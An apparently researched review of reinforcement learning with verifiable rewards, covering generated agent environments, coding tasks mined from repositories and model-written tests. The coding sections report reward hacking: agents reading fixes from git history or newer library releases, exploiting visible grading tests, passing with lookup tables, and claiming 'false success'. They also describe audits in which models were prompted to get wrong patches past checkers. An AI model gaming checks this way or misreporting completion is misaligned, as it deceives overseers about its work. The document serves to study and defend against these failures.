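# Extending verifiable rewards with generated environments, tasks and checkers

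## Programmatic rewards and the shortage of tasks that have them

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores instead of examples to copy. A language model repeatedly attempts tasks, something scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt, from the first word to the last action, is called a rollout. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to write out a perfect answer, but every rollout needs a score, and even a small experiment can produce tens of thousands of rollouts.

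For chatbots, the score usually came from a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that model with a program. For example, the program checks the final answer to a maths problem against an answer key, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reward takes little compute and needs no human labels, and many researchers assumed it would be hard for a policy to game.

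A checker (a "verifier" in much of the literature) is a program that runs on a finished attempt and returns pass or fail. A programmatic reward is a reward that a checker computes without any judgment by a language model.

### An order to cancel

A math task with a programmatic reward needs little more than a question and an answer key, but a task for an agent, a model that acts through software over many steps, needs more. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, tests customer-service agents using a retail database. In one kind of task, a customer writes in to cancel an order. The customer is a simulator, a language model that follows a script. The agent can look up the customer, read the order and call a function that cancels it. The shop's rules require the agent, before cancelling the order, to confirm the customer's identity, ask for a reason, list the details of the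 cancellation and wait for an explicit yes.

The environment is the software the agent acts in: the database, the functions that read and change it, and the simulated customer. The task is one job in that environment, here cancelling a particular customer's order. The same environment can host many tasks. After the conversation ends, the checker compares the database with the state a correct cancellation would leave, regardless of the steps the agent took. This is called a state-based check.

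A judge, by contrast, is a language model that reads the attempt and scores it. The database doesn't record some aspects of the conversation, such as whether the agent explained the refund clearly, so only a judge or a person can assess them. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a 2026 overview, describes judges as taking less effort to write than checkers and being easier to game.

Results from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, suggest why developers prefer to check the database where they can. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 published runs by eight models. In the retail shop, the checker marked 895 of 4,029 runs as failures. In 47% of those failures, the agent finished as if it had done the job, but the database did not match, which the paper calls false success. A judge that saw only the transcript could easily pass such a run. The 47% figure assumes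 that the checker's verdicts are correct, though checkers also make mistakes.

Checkers make two kinds of error. One is false acceptance, where the checker passes a run that should fail. Suppose an agent cancels the right order without waiting for the customer's yes. This breaks the shop's rules, but the checker passes the run because the final database is correct. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can pass in τ-bench despite a breach of this sort.

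A false rejection occurs when a checker fails a correct attempt. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, found cases among τ-bench's cancellation tasks. The customer's script gave no reason for cancelling, yet the expected result recorded the reason as "no longer needed". If the simulated customer improvised and said the order was a mistake, an agent that recorded that reason could fail. In another task, the expected result charged a credit card, although the customer had never asked to change the payment method from PayPal. Wu and colleagues edited the scripts or expected results of 18 tasks, even though people had written the benchmark and already partly corrected it.

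In all these cases the code compares the two databases correctly. The errors are in what the goal state contains or leaves out, so debugging the comparison code would not find them. With other checkers, the most common kind of error depends on what they examine. According to Gupta and Joshi, programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones in an unexpected format ("0.5" where the key has "1/2"), while unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected output, mostly err by accepting wrong programs.

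### What eight attempts teach

A pass or a fail does not yet say how to change the policy. The most common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. The policy attempts the same task several times, the checker marks each rollout, and the algorithm compares every rollout with its own group. The result of the comparison is the group-relative advantage:

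advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Say the policy tries the cancellation task eight times and the checker passes two rollouts. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update then makes the words and actions of the two successes more likely and those of the six failures less likely. (Some versions use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight inside the square root. The advantages are then +1.62 and −0.54.)

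The rarer outcome carries more weight. Had seven of the eight passed, each success would have earned only +0.38 and the single failure −2.65.

If all eight rollouts pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight fail and the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so implementations either set the advantages to zero directly or add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Either way, the eight rollouts use compute, but the policy learns nothing from the task.

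Groups without signal are common. If the policy solves a task with probability p, a group of G rollouts has no signal with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For eight rollouts, that is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 66% when p is 0.95 or 0.05, and 92% when p is 0.99 or 0.01. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt each of 37,970 maths problems eight times before any training. The model got 51.4% of them either wrong every time or right every time.

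Developers can avoid some of this waste. One method generates extra rollouts and discards groups in which every rollout gets the same reward. Koyluoglu's method predicts which problems will produce mixed rewards, and it removed between 55% and 96% of the empty groups, depending on the setup. But selecting among existing tasks only shifts effort towards those that still provide a signal. Koyluoglu points out that no selection method can create a signal where the policy's chance of success is zero.

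### Task sets wear out

Training raises success rates, so a policy gradually runs out of tasks it can learn from. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for converting ordinary text into checkable questions, measured this effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Only about 25% of the 136,000 tasks in its training mix still produced both successes and failures, and the model now always passed or always failed the rest.

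The 75% comes from one model and one collection, and it counts both tasks the model has mastered and tasks it never solves, some of which might become useful later. Even so, stronger models seem to run out of useful tasks sooner. The same training recipe had kept improving a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over two thousand steps, but when Lu and colleagues applied it to a 4-billion-parameter model, performance levelled off or fell after about 300.

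The obvious solution is to add more tasks, but each one needs a checker. In practice, this has meant maths problems whose answers a parser can read and programming problems with tests to run, which are what the early reasoning models trained on. Lu and colleagues note that dataset builders typically discard anything with a long or open-ended solution, including mathematical proofs and medical diagnosis. Even in programming, questions are easier to obtain than checkers. rStar-Coder, a set of synthetic coding problems, obtained usable tests for only 380,000 of 1,656,000 questions. Some researchers write generators by hand that can produce endless variants of a puzzle, but each generator takes design work, and Lu and colleagues consider it hard to build more than a few hundred.

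The shortage is even worse for agents. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a typical agent benchmark contains a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, which is enough to evaluate a model but far too few to train one.

AI companies can also buy tasks. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, and heard that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. The prices they heard for replicas ranged from about $20,000 for a copy of a website to around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product like Slack. At those task prices, a set of 136,000 would cost between $27 million and $272 million. A large lab can afford that. Anthropic, for example, had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Investors are also funding suppliers. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable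 AI agents*, reported that the startup raised the money in July 2026 to build training environments.

Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to growth, above all making sure that a high score means the policy completed the task. Their chief worry was reward hacking, where a policy earns the reward in a way the task's author did not intend, such as looking up the fix in a code repository's later history. A bad task wastes computing as well as its purchase price. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, an environment company, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task.

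### The coverage gap and what a pipeline can generate

The tasks that never had a checker outnumber those that have been exhausted. The coverage gap is the set of tasks that matter but that only a judge or a person can score. Its size is hard to measure, but Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, provides a rough proxy. It matched 29 public agent benchmarks to a standard catalogue of American jobs and found that they touched 924 of 18,797 work tasks, about 5%. At least one task had five or more benchmark prompts in 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, compared with 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

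Mercor sells training data and environments, so it benefits from reporting a large gap. The map also leaves out whatever the labs have built privately. A task counted as "covered" may still lack a checker, because some benchmark prompts may rely on a judge for their score. Someone might also be able to write a checker for an "uncovered" task, since plenty of office work ends in a changed record or a filled-in spreadsheet, much as the cancellation ends in a changed database.

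Generation looks most promising for that last group. Since 2025, researchers and companies have had language models write the missing parts: the environment, the task, the checker and a reference solution. For the shop, the environment would be the database, its contents and the functions that act on it. The task would be the customer's request about an order in the database. The checker would be the code that inspects the database afterwards. The reference solution, which is held to be correct, could be the sequence of function calls that looks up the order and cancels it. It is used to test the other parts. If the checker fails the reference solution, something is broken, and the pipeline can repair the task or drop it.

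Not every pipeline generates all four. Some start from an environment that people built and add only tasks and checkers. Others have a strong model attempt each task instead of generating a written solution. Endless Terminals, a system that generates command-line tasks, samples 16 attempts at each task from a frontier model and keeps the task only if at least one passes. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that this step discards roughly half of the tasks that reach it. Some of the discarded tasks may be sound but too hard for the model, since a broken task and a very hard one can both produce 16 failures.

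A pass is weaker evidence when the same model wrote both the reference solution and the checker. If the model overlooks the rule about waiting for the customer to confirm, it can omit that step from both. The solution then passes, the task enters the training set, and the policy earns full reward for cancelling orders without asking.

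## Coding tasks rebuilt from public repositories

A reference solution is more credible when a person wrote it to fix a real problem, and public software contains many such solutions. On GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, users report bugs or request features in short texts called issues. A developer then proposes a code change, called a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve. Many pull requests also add tests. A merged pull request can therefore supply most of a training task. The issue describes the job, the code change is the reference solution, and the tests can serve as the checker.

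To turn a past fix in a public repository into a coding task, someone has to rebuild the software as it stood just before the fix, with the right versions of the programming language and every library it uses. The repository doesn't supply this environment, which is needed to run the tests. The benchmark SWE-bench introduced this kind of task in 2023. Newer pipelines use language-model agents for the rebuilding, which makes it possible to produce tens of thousands of tasks.

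### From a pull request to a checker

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, published one such pipeline, OpenSWE, in full, along with the 45,320 environments it produced. OpenSWE starts by selecting pull requests from Python repositories with at least five GitHub stars. Each pull request must link to an issue with a description and change more than just tests.

An agent then skims the repository, mainly files such as the README, for setup instructions, library versions and test commands. A second agent uses this information to write a Dockerfile, a recipe for building a container (an isolated system with its own files and installed software). Early trials often failed because downloads timed out, so Fu and colleagues prepared base containers for each version of Python and copied the code in from a local store.

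The task description is the issue itself. A third agent writes the checker, a script that runs the tests related to the issue and prints whether they passed. The agent may add tests for cases that the pull request left out.

The pipeline then runs the script twice. In the first run it adds the new tests but leaves the bug in place, and the script must report a failure. In the second it also applies the developer's fix, and every test must pass.

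Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever someone creates an event on 29 February. A pull request corrects the date function and adds a test that creates such an event. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. Another test creates an event on 1 March and passes on both versions. Pass-to-pass tests like this one catch a policy whose fix for 29 February stops events on other dates from working.

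The two runs show that the tests respond to the developer's fix, but not how they respond to the thousands of other patches (sets of edits to the code) that a policy will write during training.

A fourth agent reads the logs, even when both runs went as required, because a script can print a fixed result without testing anything. If a run failed, this agent works out whether the container or the script caused the failure and returns the task to the agent responsible. It can also give up on a task, such as when two required libraries conflict.

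### What 572,114 pull requests yielded

Fu and colleagues ran the pipeline on 64 machines for about two weeks, using the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 for the agents. It turned 45,320 of about 572,000 pull requests (about 8%) into working environments. These environments came from 12,800 repositories and cost $891,000 to build, or about $20 each.

That is far below the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain heard from the industry, but a working environment isn't necessarily a useful task. Fu and colleagues identify two risks. One is that the pull request doesn't match the issue. In their example, the issue asks for a check of a full commit hash (the long code that identifies one version of a repository), yet the tests pass if the first seven characters match. The other is that the task is trivial, because an issue may name the file and the exact text to change, leaving the policy little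 to work out.

Neither fault shows up in the two test runs, because the developer's fix passes its own tests in both cases. Fu and colleagues therefore filtered by difficulty. They had another model, GLM-4.7, attempt every task four times and kept its successful attempts only for tasks it solved once or twice. This removes very easy and impossible tasks but, like the filter in Endless Terminals, also removes some hard ones that can be solved. It also keeps a mismatched task if the model happens to pass it once.

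The filtering cost another $576,000 and left about 13,000 successful attempts on about 9,000 tasks. The total cost of $1.47 million works out to about $163 for each of those tasks, close to the bottom of the commercial range. Part of that total paid for the attempts, which the team used as training data.

Fu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, rather than reinforcement learning. They trained two older open models, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, on the successful attempts and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for fairness. With the agent software SWE-agent, the smaller model solved 62.4% of the tasks and the larger one solved 66.0%. The same models trained on SWE-rebench, an earlier collection of repository tasks, solved 50.2% and 63.4%.

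OpenSWE helped the smaller model a good deal and the larger one slightly. Fu and colleagues credit the quality and diversity of their environments, but OpenSWE also has more than twice as many environments as the version of SWE-rebench they used, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of quantity from that of quality and diversity. Combining the two collections raised the larger model's score to 68.0% and lowered the smaller one's to 61.4%.

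These results are little evidence of how well the checkers would work as rewards. Fine-tuning uses the checker only to select which finished attempts the model will imitate. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps trying new patches against the same tests, so it has many more chances to find one that passes for the wrong reason.

### Planting a bug instead of finding one

Most code has no suitable pull request. SWE-smith, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't need one. According to Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, it inserts bugs into working repositories and keeps the tests that catch them. The original code is the reference solution. One environment can host many bugs, so it is rebuilt once per repository instead of once per task. SWE-smith now has 88,130 tasks in eight programming languages.

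In the calendar program, a model might change a comparison in the date function so that it mishandles leap years. If the existing tests still pass, the pipeline discards the bug, because those tests couldn't verify a fix.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of about 800,000 tasks in more than nine languages, some 18 times as many as in OpenSWE. The team started from SWE-smith and three similar collections, then planted bugs using hand-written rules and models that rewrote parts of the code. It kept a bug only if existing tests failed and undoing the change made them pass. A model then wrote an issue for each bug, and the pipeline removed the test files that exposed the bug so that the policy couldn't work backwards from them.

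The main drawback is limited realism. Planted bugs usually sit in one function or file, according to the Baidu Qianfan Team's *SWE-Hub* (2026), whereas many real failures arise from interactions between several parts of a program. One component of SWE-Hub builds on SWE-smith to make simple bugs in bulk. A separate agent plants faults that cross module boundaries, with symptoms that may appear far from the altered code. It also writes an issue as a user would, describing what went wrong without naming the cause.

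Planting bugs also limits the tasks to what the existing tests cover. A poorly tested part of a program yields few tasks, even if it is important, because the tests miss most bugs there.

### Tasks from features that already work

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, describes CodeMidas, a method that creates tasks without a past fix or a planted bug. Agents search a codebase for a feature that already works and write a specification of its observable behaviour, which the policy must then reproduce. In the calendar program, the agents might pick the function that exports events and describe what the exported file must contain. The method can use almost any repository because no developer needs to have written an issue about the feature, but an agent also has to derive the tests.

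Xiaomi's team checks its coding tasks, whatever their source, in two ways. The first is a stability check, which requires tasks with a reference patch to give the same fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass results in eight reruns. This removes flaky tests, whose results vary for reasons unrelated to the code, such as timing.

The second is an audit. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent receives the specification, the tests, the reference patch and the full record of all four attempts. The auditor first states what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the checker's. If the checker passed an attempt that the auditor considers wrong, the tests may be too weak. If the checker failed an attempt that the auditor considers correct, the tests may be too strict, or something in the environment may have broken.

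The auditor is a judge, but it runs before training and doesn't set the reward. One audit can serve every later rollout of the task. Because the judge can make mistakes, a disagreement only marks a task for further review.

During training, Xiaomi's team also used a model-based grader to compare attempts within each group and to cancel the reward for confirmed reward hacking. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the cost of training the larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. That model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6 over the run. The training mixed coding with office work, visual design and cybersecurity, so the rise can't be credited to repository tasks alone.

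### Beyond Python

Developers of coding models now routinely build environments from public repositories. Z.ai built more than 10,000 environments in nine languages for its GLM-5 model. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes building more than 100,000 in 12 languages. The team's share of successful builds rose from 16.5% to 57.2%, largely because it reused prepared base environments, templates for common build systems and recipes that had worked before.

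Hardware design is a harder case. Engineers describe circuits in code and test them in simulators, and each project needs its own combination of tools. *OriGent* (Cui, Zhou and Zhuo, 2026) adapted the method to 90 public hardware repositories and obtained 18,257 tasks. More than half of the candidate pull requests changed no tests, so an agent wrote new tests, guided by the developer's fix.

Cui and colleagues tightened the fail-to-pass rule by requiring each test to fail on the old code because the circuit behaves incorrectly, not because of a build error or a timeout. They had a model write the task description last, after the tests had been validated, so that it would mention everything the tests required. A second agent checked each description against the original pull request and revised 51.7% of them, a high rate given that the model had access to the tests and the fix when it wrote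 them.

*OriGent* also offers some of the clearest evidence that repository tasks provide useful rewards. Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on successful attempts by DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, which raised the 35-billion-parameter model's score on HWE-Bench from 40.8% to 66.8%. HWE-Bench is a set of 417 hardware bugs from six repositories excluded from the training data. They then screened 8,199 candidate tasks for difficulty and applied GRPO to the remaining 2,163, with a pass-or-fail reward from the tests. This raised the score another 7.4 points, to 74.2%.

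Prime Intellect, which provides infrastructure for training models, gathered many of the public collections into one catalogue in July 2026. It holds about 365,000 tasks from 23 sources, all of which run through one interface. Around 198,000 are software engineering tasks, and SWE-smith's planted bugs make up 42% of those. Another 28,600 involve work at a command line.

The remaining 137,600 tasks are web and literature searches, and a judge grades at least 90,000 of them. The headline figure therefore counts tasks ready for training and overstates the number with a programmatic reward.

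### How a pipeline fools itself

An agent asked to write a script that fails before a bug fix and passes afterward can meet that requirement without testing the code's behavior. For example, the script could search the source file for a line that the fix adds, which is present only after the fix. If that script were used to grade a policy, a policy that repaired the bug with different code would fail, while one that only pasted the line into a comment would pass.

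The Qwen Team encountered agents that took similar superficial shortcuts. It added automatic detection of broken checkers and trained a dedicated model to build environments better.

Simple accidents can also produce misleading test results. Pipelines often rely on the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, where zero means success. A script returns the exit code of its last command, so if it runs the tests and then prints a closing message, it can report success even when every test failed. A missing library can also stop the tests from starting, and the resulting error looks like a failure caused by the bug. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* warns that validation by exit codes or superficial log patterns can accept environments in which the intended tests never ran.

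The KwaiKAT Team responded by reading the test framework's structured report. The team's pipeline accepts an environment only if the framework finds more than 90% of the expected tests and their results are the same across runs. OpenSWE's script uses an exit code, but it records the code immediately after the tests and has an agent inspect the log.

Published task collections contain faults their makers missed. Prime Intellect ran the reference solution for each task in five collections drawn from real code changes, repeating failed runs to separate unreliable tests from broken ones. For some collections, it also ran the tests on unchanged code to find tasks that give full reward for doing nothing.

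| Collection | Tasks before validation | Tasks after validation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

The last figure overstates how many individual tasks were faulty, because Prime Intellect dropped entire languages in which the containers were broken. Even so, the range is wide for collections whose makers all used some form of execution check. A container that worked for its makers may also fail on other machines. Fu and colleagues had to filter SWE-rebench because some reference solutions failed on their infrastructure.

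### Answers left in the environment

When a task is built from a public repository, its solution is already public. Git, the system that most projects use to track versions, stores past changes alongside the code. If a pipeline copies a repository and only rewinds it to its state before the fix, the later commits may still be there, and a policy can read the answer with one command. The KwaiKAT Team removes the entire history. Xiaomi's team keeps the history from before the bug fix, which a real developer would have, and deletes the rest.

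Agents can still find the original fix after the repository's history is deleted. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a run in which an agent had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest. The agent installed a newer release of pytest that already contained the fix and read its source code. Other agents downloaded the corrected file from GitHub or looked up the discussion of the original bug. The tests can't distinguish a patch based on these sources from one that the agent worked out itself.

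Xiaomi's team cut off network access and removed build logs, caches and compiled files that might contain traces of the solution. It then had a separate agent look for remaining leaks. The agent found many exploits that the team hadn't seen during training, and repeated rounds of cleaning exposed more. The team continued until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. It also kept auditing during training, because a policy can discover exploits that an earlier search missed.

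The tests can leak too. R2E-Gym's containers leave the grading tests in a folder that the agent can read. R2E-Gym was designed for software that attaches the tests at evaluation time, but under reinforcement learning the exposed tests show the agent what its code will be graded on. Prime Intellect hides these files until scoring starts. It considers this a partial defence because scoring still runs in the container where the agent worked, and it plans to move scoring elsewhere.

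### Human-written tests that reject correct code

Developers write tests to check their own version of a program, so a test may require details that another correct solution wouldn't share, such as the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. If the calendar's developer chose the message "Invalid date" and the policy writes "Date not valid", the policy can fix the bug and still fail the test. Prime Intellect points out that running the reference solution can never reveal this fault, because the original patch passes its own tests.

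OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave two reasons. First, models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score might reflect memorization. Second, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, a result cited in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026).

The 138 tasks were not a random sample, and tasks with unfair tests are more likely to be among those that models fail. But the flawed 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500-task benchmark is flawed. These flaws remained even though 93 Python developers had helped screen the tasks when OpenAI prepared the benchmark. Most automatically mined tasks get no such review.

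### Human-written tests that accept wrong code

Rajan looked for the opposite error. For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write an incorrect patch that would still pass. When its first attempts failed, it received the failure logs and tried again. Rajan counted 14 successes in the first version of the audit, from June 2026. Gupta and Joshi use this result when they report that an attacker found a known-incorrect patch on 28.5% of sampled tasks. They also report a rate of at least 25% for R2E-Gym, based on four of 16 tasks.

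Rajan has since corrected both numbers. Each supposedly wrong patch needed to be compared with the reference solution, and on three of the 14 tasks, the only patches that passed were correct fixes the model had written while trying to write wrong ones. Excluding those tasks lowers the rate to 22.4%. For R2E-Gym, the revised count is between two and four of 16 tasks. It can't be narrowed further because the original patches no longer exist.

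The rate also depends heavily on the attacker and on the definition of "incorrect". A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the SWE-bench tasks when it could see 30 lines of the reference solution, and on 32.0% when it couldn't. The original audit's rate falls to 8.2% if a patch counts as wrong only when it misbehaves on an input that the issue describes. All the SWE-bench tasks came from two repositories. The 28.5% is best read as one point in a range from under a tenth to over a half, not as a property of repository tests in general.

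An attack shows what a checker would accept, which may be very different from what models do when they are trying to solve the task. Rajan therefore also examined patches that had already passed. Of 5,016 passing attempts in SWE-smith's training data, 324 (6.5%) were wrong. In a sample of 384 passing attempts from Open-SWE-Traces, which Nvidia released in October 2026, nine (2.3%) were wrong. In two of those nine, the original pull request had bundled several changes and the tests covered only the ones unrelated to the issue, so a patch that ignored the issue received full reward.

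Language models made these judgments, and Rajan treats the counts as lower bounds. The attempts also came from models that weren't under pressure to exploit these particular tests. The higher rates under attack may better indicate what a policy could eventually find during reinforcement learning.

Checkers can still accept wrong patches even after more human effort. SWE-bench Pro V2, a newer benchmark, came out after 404 hours of repair work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to get wrong patches past the checker on 100 of its tasks, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible, and succeeded on 23. One patch that was supposed to rewrite database queries consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests and their answers.

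## Unit tests and puzzle checkers written by models

A pipeline can find the correct behaviour for a repository task by running the developer's fix, but a programming problem invented by a language model has no such fix. Each unit test a model writes for it needs an input and the correct output for that input. If the problem is to find the shortest route through a road network, a model can easily make up a network, but it has to solve the problem for that network to give the length of the shortest route.

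Models write poor tests when asked for them directly. *rStar-Coder* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o wrote test inputs and outputs together for contest-style programming problems, only 12.7% of the outputs were correct. *The Program Testing Ability of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) found that models that write better code also write more correct tests, which suggests that a model is a poor source of tests for problems beyond its ability.

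A model can make a test easier to write by choosing an input with an obvious answer, such as a network with a single road. The test is then correct, but many broken programs pass it.

### Outputs by majority vote

rStar-Coder produces the inputs and the outputs separately. For the inputs, GPT-4o writes two short programs per problem. One generates inputs of a requested size, and the other checks that an input obeys the limits in the problem statement. The pipeline runs the generator at sizes from 1 to 100,000. When GPT-4o wrote inputs by hand instead, most had a size of 100 or less and none exceeded 1,000, which is too small to expose a slow program.

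The outputs come from a vote, which the paper calls mutual verification. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, writes 16 solutions, and the pipeline runs them all on at least 50 inputs. If at least 60% of the solutions give identical outputs on every input, the pipeline stores those outputs as the expected ones. The threshold is 40% for problems based on harder problems from the contest site Codeforces. The idea is that correct programs all agree, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

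Only 24% of the synthesized problems passed the vote. Like the filter in Endless Terminals, the vote drops sound problems that are too hard for the solver along with broken ones. Mutual verification therefore only partly removes the original difficulty, since it finds outputs only for problems that the solver already solves fairly often.

The team measured the vote's accuracy on 64 expert-written problems with known solutions. The vote produced the correct output for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs. Accuracy on the synthetic problems could be lower, because the expert-written problems are probably clearer than the ones GPT-4o invented, and QwQ-32B may have seen some of them in training.

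Even a 3.2% error rate matters because a checker usually requires a program to pass every test, so one wrong output in the tests makes it reject every correct program. The 96.8% figure doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If they were random, only about 20% of 50-test sets would be free of them (0.968 to the power of 50). They more likely cluster, since a solution that misreads a problem gets many outputs wrong at once. Two bad problems out of the 64 could then account for all of the errors.

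Later projects have kept parts of this design. *X-Coder* (2026) also chooses the outputs by vote, then cross-checks the solutions against the resulting tests. *VeriContest* (2026) uses model-written input generators but takes the outputs from a formally verified program, one proven to meet a precise specification. It averages 246 tests per problem with much more reliable outputs, but someone has to write the program and prove it correct first.

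### A bug that wins the vote

Suppose the problem is to find the largest sum of one or more consecutive numbers in a list. A common solution keeps track of the best sum so far and starts it at zero. This works unless every number is negative. The correct answer is then the number closest to zero, but the program returns zero, as if it had chosen no numbers.

Say 11 of the 16 solutions contain this bug and the other five are correct:

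| Input | Correct answer | 11 buggy solutions | 5 correct solutions | Stored output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −3, −1, −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The buggy solutions agree on every input and make up 69% of the total, so their outputs win the vote. During training, the checker will fail every correct program and pass every program with the bug.

If no input is an all-negative list, all 16 solutions agree and every stored output is correct, but the tests accept both kinds of program. A random list of ten numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being all negative, so a generator can easily miss this case.

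Sampling more solutions wouldn't help here. The 16 attempts come from one model, which may make the same mistake most of the time, and a larger sample would only show more precisely how often it does. A solution from another source could break the tie, especially one that a person wrote and a contest site accepted.

### Tests aimed at slow and subtly wrong programs

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 contest problems that relies on human-written solutions. The pipeline runs up to eight of these programs per problem and accepts their outputs if two programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs. This excludes newly invented problems, which have no human-written solutions, but it lets the team concentrate on finding inputs that expose bad programs.

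Inefficient programs are particularly hard to catch because they often run quickly on random inputs. The team's example uses a tree, a network in which every node except the root has one parent. The task is to add up the distances from every node to the root. A naive program walks the whole path for each node. In a random tree of 100,000 nodes, the paths are short and the program needs about a million steps. If the tree is a single long chain, it needs about five billion and runs out of time.

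HardTests uses GPT-4o to look for such cases. The model first describes several flawed programs someone might write, then the situations in which each would fail or run too slowly. For each situation it writes an input generator, which the pipeline runs ten times. Other generators produce ordinary random inputs, or inputs that lead to a particular answer so that a yes-or-no problem doesn't have only "yes" cases. About a quarter of the problems also need a model-written function to compare outputs, for example when a list may be in any order. Calls to the model cost about $0.23 per problem.

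He and colleagues compared the tests' verdicts with those of the official contest judges. For the harder problems (level 4 and above on a seven-level scale), this was the share of passing programs that were actually correct:

| Who wrote the programs | Inputs written directly by GPT-4o | Tests from the older dataset TACO | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17% | 34% | 60% |
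| GPT-4o | 47% | 63% | 82% |
| People | 43% | 62% | 64% |

With the directly written inputs, 92% of the 7-billion-parameter model's passing programs were wrong. HardTests cut this share to 44% and rejected 5% of the model's correct programs.

The rates are worse for weaker models partly because those models write few correct programs. If one program in a hundred is correct, tests that wrongly accept 2% of the others will pass about two wrong programs for every correct one. Reinforcement learning on hard problems often starts with a similarly low share of correct programs.

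In a small training comparison on about 5,000 problems, Qwen3-4B's score on 105 held-out problems rose from 38.5% to 39.4% with HardTests and fell to 37.0% with TACO's tests. Differences of this size could be due to chance. The gap was wider when the model had ten tries per problem, with scores of 64.8% for HardTests and 57.1% for TACO.

Other evidence suggests that slow programs are hard to catch. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) scored 15 models on how often their tests exposed a faulty program. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 43.8% overall but only 21.2% on programs that exceeded the time limit. The study also found a large gap between these models and human experts.

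### Training the test writer

Tests might also improve if a model were rewarded for writing good ones. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) tries this with CURE, a method that trains one model to write both solutions and tests. For each problem, the model writes 16 of each, and the system runs every solution against every test. A few existing tests, assumed to be correct, determine which solutions count as correct.

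A generated test that passes all the correct solutions earns one point for each wrong solution it fails. A test that fails any correct solution loses one point for each wrong solution it passes. With six correct solutions and ten wrong ones, the rewards might look like this:

| Generated test | Correct solutions that pass | Wrong solutions that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and demanding | 6 | 3 | +7 |
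| Correct but trivial | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong expected output | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A simpler reward would give a test one point if every correct solution passes it, so a trivial test would score as high as a demanding one. When the team tried this reward, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

The reward comes from a calculation of when generated tests can tell good programs from bad ones. Let p be the share of tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. A correct program passes only the correct tests, so it passes a random test with probability p. A wrong program passes with probability pa + (1 − p)b. The difference is

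μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

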